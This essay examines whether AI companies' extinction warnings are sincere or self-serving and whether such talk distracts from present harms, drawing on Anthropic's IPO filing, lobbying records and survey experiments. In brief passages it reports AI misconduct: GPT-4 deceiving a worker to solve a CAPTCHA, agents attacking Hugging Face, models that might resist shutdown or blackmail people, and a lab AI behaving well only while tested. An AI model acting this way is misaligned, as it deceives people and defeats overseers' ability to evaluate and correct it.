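Ten weeks before his employer, Anthropic, went public, Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at 83 dollars each on 18 November. The stock-market debut was the largest on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Amodei and his six co-founders each kept a stake worth more than 18 billion dollars, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

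It is less clear whether that money encourages or discourages warnings. A shareholder gains from a warning if it makes the product look powerful, and loses if it frightens politicians into blocking data centres. Critics say the warnings benefit the companies by providing free advertising, attracting investment, encouraging regulations that burden smaller rivals most, and giving the companies a reputation for responsibility. We can test this claim against how the companies behave.

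### Fear as advertising

Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The idea applies beyond warnings of extinction. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg sells investors a "mind-control ray", an inflated claim about how well Meta can make people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is repeating the claim Zuckerberg makes to investors.

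Richard Seymour applies the idea to extinction in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says he has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but argues that a sincere warning can still help the industry, because a machine that could kill everyone sounds worth an enormous investment. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes a similar complaint that Bender made to the BBC. She called the companies' alarms part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

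Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe the alarm as an upside-down moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, newspapers and politicians stir up fear of outsiders, such as a youth subculture. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the people who sell AI are leading this panic, while asking for capital and energy to build it faster than China. They name chief executives, chief scientists and major investors as the main source of the warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the Statement on AI Risk, most of whose signatories were academics, though executives do get more attention than professors.

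The best evidence for the advertising theory is a story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model had got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The story appeared in the model's system card, which describes its training and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the humans who ran the test, so the model looked more independent than it was. No law required OpenAI to publish the card, and the story spread around the world at no cost to the company. This is only one anecdote, but it is the kind of exaggeration critics have in mind.

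Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls this sort of publicity "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. No carmaker would say this, because it would sell fewer trucks. Such an announcement would sell AI only if customers heard it as a boast, as they might if an arms manufacturer described what its missile does to a building. Some may hear it that way, but most of Anthropic's growth came from Claude, especially its programming tool Claude Code, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A company can see for itself whether a programming tool works.

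The advertising theory also does not explain where the fear came from, though it may explain why a company repeats it. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky was giving the warning years before that, with no product to sell.

The logic also has a gap, because if AI really could kill everyone, an honest warning would make it sound powerful too. We therefore cannot tell whether a warning is inflated from the fact that it flatters the product. Seymour sees this and argues separately that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. According to the summary of his essay in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face only carried out what OpenAI had set them up to do.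 Like Mitchell's objection, this is about who is to blame and does not show that the danger is any smaller.

### What Anthropic told investors

If talk of extinction attracts investment, we would expect a company to talk about it most when it is asking for money. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares, is a good place to check this.

A draft of Anthropic's IPO filing leaked in September. In it, the company acknowledged that its technology posed "existential risks to humanity", and 80 of the 261 pages dealt with risks, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the public version of 26 October, risks filled 93 of 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in the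 prospectus of Musk's SpaceX.

Most of the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing have nothing to do with extinction. The company also warned of losing key staff, running short of computing power and depending on a few large customers. The list includes Amodei's personal reputation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a danger it knew about, so lawyers include every risk they can think of.

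In some passages, Anthropic went beyond the usual, writing that its models could resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophe. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the extinction claim very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He says it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

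Seven weeks after Hubinger gave his figure, the company told investors in milder terms that advanced AI could pose existential risks if people developed it irresponsibly. This fits poorly with the theory that doom attracts investors. A defender of the theory could answer that investors had already read Hubinger's post, but a company that thought the message was worth money probably wouldn't have softened it. Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), has a simpler account of what investors pay for. He says AI companies promise them that AI will do people's jobs and that employers will give the companies part of the wages they save.

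Anthropic's share price also does not show whether the September warnings helped or hurt the company, because nobody can say what the shares would have fetched if Coxon and Hubinger had kept quiet. The newsletter Big Technology expected the warnings to damage the share sales of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Paypers reports that investors lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from as much as 2 trillion dollars in early October to between 1.2 and 1.3 trillion in November, but the cuts came after a briefing on the company's finances and a 6.4 per cent fall in technology stocks. The shares then rose 17 per cent on their first day.

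### Rules that burden rivals

Regulation can help a large company because much of the cost of complying is fixed. An annual safety audit costing 20 million dollars would take about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, but all of the revenue of a start-up with 20 million.

Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's main deep-learning team, has been one of the best-known critics of this kind. A week after the Statement on AI Risk, Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, argued that the companies also gain when regulators spend time on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, because that leaves less time for new laws on privacy, transparency or monopolies, which might cost the companies money. Later that year, he accused large firms of stoking the fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

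The lobbying record gives this charge some support, since OpenAI seems to want regulation in general but dislike specific rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act.

But the best-known bill prompted by fears of catastrophe would have burdened the largest companies rather than start-ups. California's SB 1047 would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic won some amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

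Critics also disagree about what the companies want. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist is sceptical of Anthropic's good intentions, and related commentary in the newspaper calls the industry's proposals "tantamount to self-regulation". Rules that weak would not burden a small rival much. The companies could want light rules for themselves or heavy rules for others, but critics who accuse them of both should say which proposals would be light on the companies and which would be heavy on others.

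The theory that the warnings are marketing fits the events of September 2026 badly. The newsletter Big Technology concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure", because politicians used them to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres just when the companies needed to grow fast enough to justify their valuations.

### A reputation for caution

The strongest theory is that warnings make a company look like the responsible one. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and that AI's mix of risk and promise is in some ways the company's main selling point. The newsletter The State of AI notes that for five years, talking about existential risk had very little downside for Anthropic and set it apart from competitors.

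This theory also explains why anyone would build something they think may kill everyone. Seymour writes that "the risk is the justification", because the builders reason that if conscientious people do not build superintelligence, reckless people will. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* objects that this reasoning replaces the question of whether to build such a system with the question of how, and notes that nearly all the insiders who warn of doom still work at the labs.

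A company's reputation for caution is easier to believe when it has lost money by being cautious. Anthropic told investors that it had lost revenue by refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That was a real sacrifice, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders believe AI could cause human extinction, because it concerned weapons and surveillance, the harms that critics like Gebru want companies to worry about.

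OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant, as is the delay of its own share sale, which Altman has attributed to safety concerns. But The Paypers reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027 and was meanwhile seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the delay may not cost it much.

Amodei gave up even less by calling for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and its main business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic has a respectable reason to wait for the others, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to another. But it doesn't have to give anything up until its rivals agree.

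### Tobacco and oil

People who believe the warnings often contrast AI companies with cigarette makers. They argue that companies with dangerous products hide the danger, so a company that advertises it must mean what it says. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, telling smokers that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused lung cancer. An executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s on, but the company later spent years stressing the uncertainty in public.

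The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker than it looks, because smokers were already dying and their families could sue, whereas nobody can sue over extinction. A fairer comparison would use a harm that companies can be sued over, and in those cases AI companies behave much more like other companies. When the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in 2025, the company denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. It may have a good legal defence, but critics have noticed that AI companies speak freely about a catastrophe that may never happen and turn to their lawyers when someone has died.

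The tobacco story does suggest a useful test, which is to compare what executives say in public with what they say in private. Cigarette makers lost their credibility because their private memos differed from their public statements. If AI executives did not believe their own warnings, we would expect their private messages to show it. The emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that they did believe them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided that the answer was almost certainly no.

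### When it is fair to consider the source

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks would like the work, but that doesn't affect whether there is water in the attic.

C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining what made him so silly. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* comes close to this when it recounts that Yudkowsky wrote a 122-chapter Harry Potter story and that members of his online community had nightmares about a vengeful future AI, but it makes clear that none of this is a reason to dismiss him. FionnM, a commenter on Freddie deBoer's newsletter, complained of Bulverism in deBoer's account of why people believe in AI utopias, although he agreed with deBoer that AI is unlikely to kill everyone within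 the lifetime of anyone now alive.

A speaker's interests matter a great deal when others have only the speaker's word for a claim. Anyone can examine the argument that an AI system has a reason to resist being switched off, so it makes no difference who gains from it. Hugging Face and METR, neither of which is part of OpenAI, described the July attack, so that part of the evidence does not rest on OpenAI's word. But when a company describes how an unreleased model behaved in its own tests, outsiders have to trust the company. They also have to trust Hubinger's 10 per cent figure, because he published no calculation that others could check.

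### What a warning tells us about sincerity

Suppose you know nothing about a certain employee of an AI company, and you think it is equally likely that she sincerely believes in the danger and that she does not. Then she gives a public warning. Someone sincere would do this with a probability of 0.6, say, since some people who are afraid keep quiet. Someone insincere would do it with a probability of 0.5, because warning pays. The chance that she is sincere is now

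P(sincere) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

So her warning has raised your estimate from 50 per cent to 55, which is hardly worth having.

Now suppose she also gives up her shares in the company in order to speak. Few people would do that, even if they were sincere, so let the probability be 0.2 for a sincere speaker and 0.02 for an insincere one.

P(sincere) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

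An act that requires sacrifice is much rarer than an easy warning, but a sincere person is ten times as likely as an insincere one to do it, compared with only 1.2 times as likely to give the warning. The strength of the evidence depends only on that ratio, not on how rare the act is. The prospectus is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe for the same reason, since their lawyers would have wanted the danger listed whether or not the leaders believed in it.

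Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, comes close to the second case. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Hinton is harder to place. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, but he was 75, and leaving a job at that age is a smaller sacrifice than it was for Coxon at 27.

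Resigning can also bring rewards, such as the podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI that Big Technology mentions. If those rewards raised the insincere person's probability of resigning from 0.02 to 0.1, the chance that our employee was sincere would fall from 91 per cent to 67 per cent.

Even if you were certain that she was sincere, she could still be wrong. In 1844 followers of the American preacher William Miller left crops in the fields because they sincerely but wrongly believed that Christ would return on 22 October.

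People's fear of extinction is evidence of danger only to the extent that they are more likely to feel it when the danger is real than when it is not. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and people with the same worry have good reason to apply there. You would therefore expect many employees to be worried even if there were no danger. Suppose 60 per cent of staff would sincerely believe in the danger if it were real, and 40 per cent if it were not. If you had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the danger was real, learning that a randomly chosen employee sincerely believed in it would raise your estimate to about 7 per cent.

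### The critics' interests

Sceptics have interests too, and some are just as large. Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies. He recommends Marc Andreessen's essay against the "moral panic" over AI, and Andreessen is a venture capitalist with large investments in the industry, so strict rules could cost him a fortune. An investor like that has a reason to say there is nothing to fear whether or not he believes it, so the statement reveals very little about his views.

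The industry's critics usually have less money at stake, but none of those named here could easily change sides and say that AI might kill everyone. Hanna and Bender have published *The AI Con*, Marcus writes books and a newsletter, and Gebru's institute depends on foundation grants. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that fellow academics who denounce technology's harms often choose to study the newest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the things hurting people now.

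Audiences also influence what writers say. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes the left for mostly refusing to take AI seriously, and a writer for a left-wing magazine might lose readers by agreeing with billionaires. But writers and magazines can resist that pressure. Eight days before Jacobin published Seymour's piece, it ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which argues that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them will mean taking on the industry's power. Lovely is a journalist, so the theory that warnings of doom are a sales pitch does not explain his view well.

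People outside the industry who warn about AI also have interests at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares have a bestseller and a research institute that depends on donations. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher at a safety charity who said the danger was negligible would undermine the case for her own job, so her statement would deserve the same extra weight as that of an AI company employee who gave up her shares to say the danger was real.

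The people with the least to gain usually have less access to the models than those with more at stake. Most academics can test a model only after a company has released it, while those who see it earlier are paid by the company or need its permission. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. The public would then have to take less on trust, if the evaluators can publish their findings without asking Anthropic first.

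## Whether fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms

Even a sincere warning from someone with nothing to gain can do harm if it makes people care less about other problems. Melanie Mitchell told El País in April 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now" (quoted by Swoboda and colleagues). This worry predates ChatGPT. One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) pointed out that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid. That makes them easy to talk about, but it doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there.

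### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction charge into a formal argument, in an article that has since passed peer review and appeared in the journal Ethics and Information Technology. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while asking to regulate themselves;
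   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their proposals at future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The paper concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

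For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 25.2 billion dollars, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, since it attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. Talk of extinction may not explain the prominence of executives either, because they also dominated the debates about tobacco and energy, where they played the risks down. Google's response to a present problem is evidence against the claim that companies steer the conversation towards the future. Its chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation,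 because frightened people tend to want rules now. They also doubt the fourth effect, which depends on what lawmakers have proposed and passed.

They also reject the second premise, because more attention to one issue does not always mean less for the other. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might think it urgent to clean a dataset of bias and toxic language, while someone worried about extinction might think it useless. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported".

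That verdict is fair to the argument as they wrote it, but they left out the simplest argument for the conclusion. All four effects concern investors, companies and politicians. Mitchell's complaint doesn't depend on any of them. It requires only that people have limited concern and direct it at the wrong thing. The conclusion might still be true even if someone completely refuted the first premise.

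### When one worry displaces another

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post that people should worry about what AI does now instead of about superintelligence. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), Scott Alexander applies the same form of argument to other subjects. He writes that hardly anyone says we should worry about police who fake evidence instead of police brutality. He has not heard people say that we should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics.

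He thinks the police example sounds wrong because anger at one kind of abuse increases anger at the other. Other worries, such as obstruction in Congress and new variants of COVID, are too unrelated to affect each other. He borrows terms from economics, calling two worries complements if worrying more about one makes people worry more about the other, and substitutes if it makes them worry less. He says sarcastically that near-term and long-term AI risk must be the only two substitutes in the intellectual universe.

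This test is unreliable because an argument can sound odd for being rude and still be correct. Alexander partly concedes this when he suggests that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack one another's causes. People also do make such arguments. In February 2020, many commentators told the public to worry about flu rather than the new coronavirus, and people who want to go to Mars have heard for decades that we should fix the Earth first.

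Some kinds of attention are also limited. When the US Senate spends an hour debating one bill, it can't spend that hour on another, whereas students talking late at night can worry about as many problems as they like.

Another objection to Alexander, made without data, concerns credibility. If superintelligence sounds like science fiction, talking about it may make everyone who worries about AI look foolish, including people who study biased algorithms. Mowshowitz argues in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, also without data, that the damage goes the other way. He says the "ethics" side has made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials are slow to listen to warnings about extinction.

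We should expect concern about extinction to crowd out concern about present harms when someone has a fixed amount to divide and treats the two problems as close substitutes. Alexander gives the example of an agency with a disability budget, which can fund research into cures or support for disabled people now. Even when a budget is fixed, spending less on extinction risk frees money for present harms only if they are the funder's next priority. Alexander says that if Elon Musk stopped funding research on long-term AI risk, he would probably spend the money on something like a giant tunnel through the moon, not on algorithmic bias.

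Present harms can get more attention even as their share of the attention paid to AI falls, if the total grows. Suppose a woman reads about AI for ten minutes a week and spends nine of them on jobs and deepfakes. After a researcher resigns with a warning that everyone may die, she reads for thirty minutes a week and spends twelve of them on jobs and deepfakes. Present harms have fallen from 90 per cent of her reading about AI to 40 per cent, but she spends three more minutes on them. The extra twenty minutes came from other subjects, such as football or the war in Ethiopia.

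Concern about one problem is likely to increase concern about another when the two share a cause or a remedy, as Brauner and Chan say AI's present harms and the risk of extinction do. Alexander gives a technical example in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Researchers found that an AI in a laboratory had learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and went back to its faults afterwards. This is a small version of what safety researchers fear from a superintelligence, and it would also be a serious problem in software that helps decide who gets parole. One of Alexander's readers argued that fixing today's problems will teach us something about the long-term threat, if there is one. Alexander mostly agreed, but he would rather study toy versions of the later problems now than meet them for the first time in systems that can fight back.

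Efforts to prevent extinction overlap only partly with efforts to reduce present harms. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that halting the development of more powerful AI would also help with job loss and authoritarian uses, or at least give people time to deal with them. That works for harms that get worse as AI improves, but it wouldn't help someone whose parole depends on a simple formula that a court already uses, because the formula would stay in use after a halt.

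### Five headlines and a questionnaire

The most direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

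Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

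Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

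The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so they also calculated an adjusted P-value that allows for this.

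| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
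| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

As intended, the headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted readers from immediate risks, concern about those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven listed effects on that concern are positive, although only one of the six is still statistically significant after the adjustment. Mowshowitz overstates the result when he says that the headlines seem "to clearly increase" concern about immediate risks.

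The paper's best evidence for the critics may be a result from the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P-value of 0.051 just misses the threshold for significance. They also rated those harms as slightly more likely. A contrast effect could produce this pattern, because a biased hiring program would seem as common as before but less important compared with extinction.

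The third study did not find the fall again. Working back from its P-value, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. The same calculation for the second study gives a fall of between about 0.1 and 0.7 points. If both studies were measuring the same effect, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in a hundred tries, though such gaps will sometimes appear among so many comparisons. Half of the second study's participants were British, which may have mattered. Participants in that study also rated only one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

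The impact question may also be a poor measure. In the third study, participants rated the potential impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. Few people can believe that human extinction would matter about as much as biased software, so many participants probably gave any bad outcome a high number, which would hide much of the difference in how serious they thought the risks were.

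Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title. Hoes was more careful still in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### What five headlines cannot show

Each participant saw the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Someone who reads about extinction every day for a year, or hears a long argument for it, might react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject well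 changed their minds less. The audience had chosen to attend, so it is a poor guide to the general public, but the shift was large. If distraction grows with fear, five headlines may not frighten people enough to reveal it. Surveys before and after such an event could easily ask about job loss and surveillance too.

Hoes and Gilardi also compared readers of existential headlines with people who had read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests, and then readers don't learn what the other story would have taught them. This can happen without any change in people's capacity for worry. It depends on what editors choose to print, so only a count of newspaper stories can show whether it happens.

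The ratings also didn't make participants choose between problems, since they could give every problem a ten. Hoes and Gilardi collected some answers that do force a choice, including rankings of risks, and they asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. But they used only the ratings to judge whether fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. Rankings would have been a better test of priorities, because putting extinction first means putting something else lower.

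The paper's conclusion covers only how concern about extinction affects concern about present harms. The commenter on Mowshowitz's post who favoured halting development also noted that it does not conclude the reverse, that concern about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. The experiment could help answer that too, since one group read only about immediate dangers and then rated existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi have put their data online, so anyone can check.

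Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology and still rejects much of the case for alarm, had abandoned the distraction argument before the paper appeared. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that he had been wrong about it and had been saying so for over a year. He believes that fear of extinction has weakened neither individuals' concern about present harms nor the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have mostly refused to work together.

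Other critics would say that Hoes and Gilardi tested the wrong thing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the danger is a regime of power that companies have already built "under the cover of inevitable technical progress and existential peril". If so, a company could benefit from talk of extinction even when every reader still cares about discrimination, because the talk would have to influence regulators rather than readers.

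### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists studied this trade-off long before anyone applied it to AI. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge environmental risks, popularised the idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which worrying about one danger leaves less capacity to worry about others. She and her colleagues found that as farmers on the Argentine pampas worried more about the climate, they worried less about politics, although the politics had not changed. Concern about climate change also dipped in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. That fits the theory, but a political campaign against climate science in the same years may also have contributed.

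The pandemic was a much larger test of whether people have a fixed amount of worry. If they do, fear of COVID should have reduced their concern about other problems. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that concern about climate change had held up. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber herself, reported in 2023 that the pandemic did reduce attention to climate change, for example on Twitter, but that people who grew more worried about COVID tended to grow more worried about the climate too. Their results fit a finite pool of attention much better than a finite pool of worry.

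The difference between worry and attention matters when judging whether talk of extinction distracts people from social problems. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how bad various problems were, which is closer to measuring worry. They did not measure what participants read or talked about the following week. A person can think algorithmic discrimination is as serious as she did last year but stop clicking on articles about it, and a politician who counts clicks would notice the change.

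Agenda-setting is the power of the news media to influence which issues people think about. In his 1992 paper *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Jian-Hua Zhu argued for a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, in which the public has room for only a few issues at a time, so a new one has to push out an old one. He examined how the Gulf War, a recession and the federal budget deficit competed for Americans' attention. Researchers in this tradition usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Anyone who answers "the war" cannot also answer "the deficit", so the question itself produces some of the competition it measures.

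Zhu's theory and Hoes and Gilardi's results can therefore both be right. Extinction from AI might displace job loss from AI, or inflation, on a list of national priorities, even though people may show no trade-off when they rate each danger separately.

### People who worry about both

Surveys suggest that worries about AI tend to go together. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), researchers asked Americans about eight uses of AI that might worry them, including an AI robot recommending a treatment for their cancer and fake phone calls that trick people into giving up their credit card numbers. The answers formed a reliable scale, with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how closely a set of answers move together. For k questions with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is roughly

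alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With eight questions and an alpha of 0.87, the average correlation between pairs of questions is about 0.46, so a person who worries a lot about one use of AI is quite likely to worry about another.

This is weaker evidence against crowding out than it seems. Rich people spend more than poor people on both food and holidays, even though each person who spends more on food has less left for holidays. Similarly, anxious people may worry more than calm people about everything, even if each person's capacity for worry is fixed. Testing whether one worry displaces another requires experiments or studies that follow the same people over time. The eight questions also concern particular uses of AI, and worry about extinction may not follow the same pattern. In Hoes and Gilardi's own data, answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors.

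*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) collects older polls in which concern about present harms was much more common than fear of catastrophe. Across several countries, 53 per cent of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. In an American poll, 34 per cent thought that highly advanced AI would be harmful, and 12 per cent feared a catastrophe. The polls had different questions and respondents, so their results are only roughly comparable. But if about one person in eight feared a catastrophe, that fear cannot have displaced much of the public's concern about work.

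Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each area 12.5 per cent. The top of the list includes both catastrophic and social dangers, and some, such as cyberattacks, are both.

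The same study illustrates how much the form of the question matters. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated how severe each risk was. The two questions went to partly different people, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a campaigner could cite whichever list supports their claim about how much people care about a problem.

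Some campaigners doubt that talk of extinction moves the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have no obvious reason to understate the power of such messages. They blame people's tendency to avoid thoughts of death, the difficulty of imagining exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to people's own lives. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation reached over 100 million views, so the public's response may have changed in the autumn of 2026. But if people soon forget warnings about extinction, those warnings are unlikely to distract them from concerns about their jobs.

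### The committed

Most of this evidence is about people who think about AI only occasionally. Distraction is more plausible among people who have devoted their lives to one side of the argument. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Washington Post article that quoted critics who said believers in existential risk obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Yudkowsky has made the opposite complaint, that small modern issues which obviously wouldn't kill everyone derailed the effort to prevent something that would.

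In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander writes that short-term and long-term problems are "naturally aligned", and that nobody has to put down one to promote the other. He admits that he tends to put down research on present-day AI himself, because he doesn't find much of it convincing. But he stresses that this is his own opinion, and that the leaders of work on long-term risk keep offering alliances to people who focus on short-term problems.

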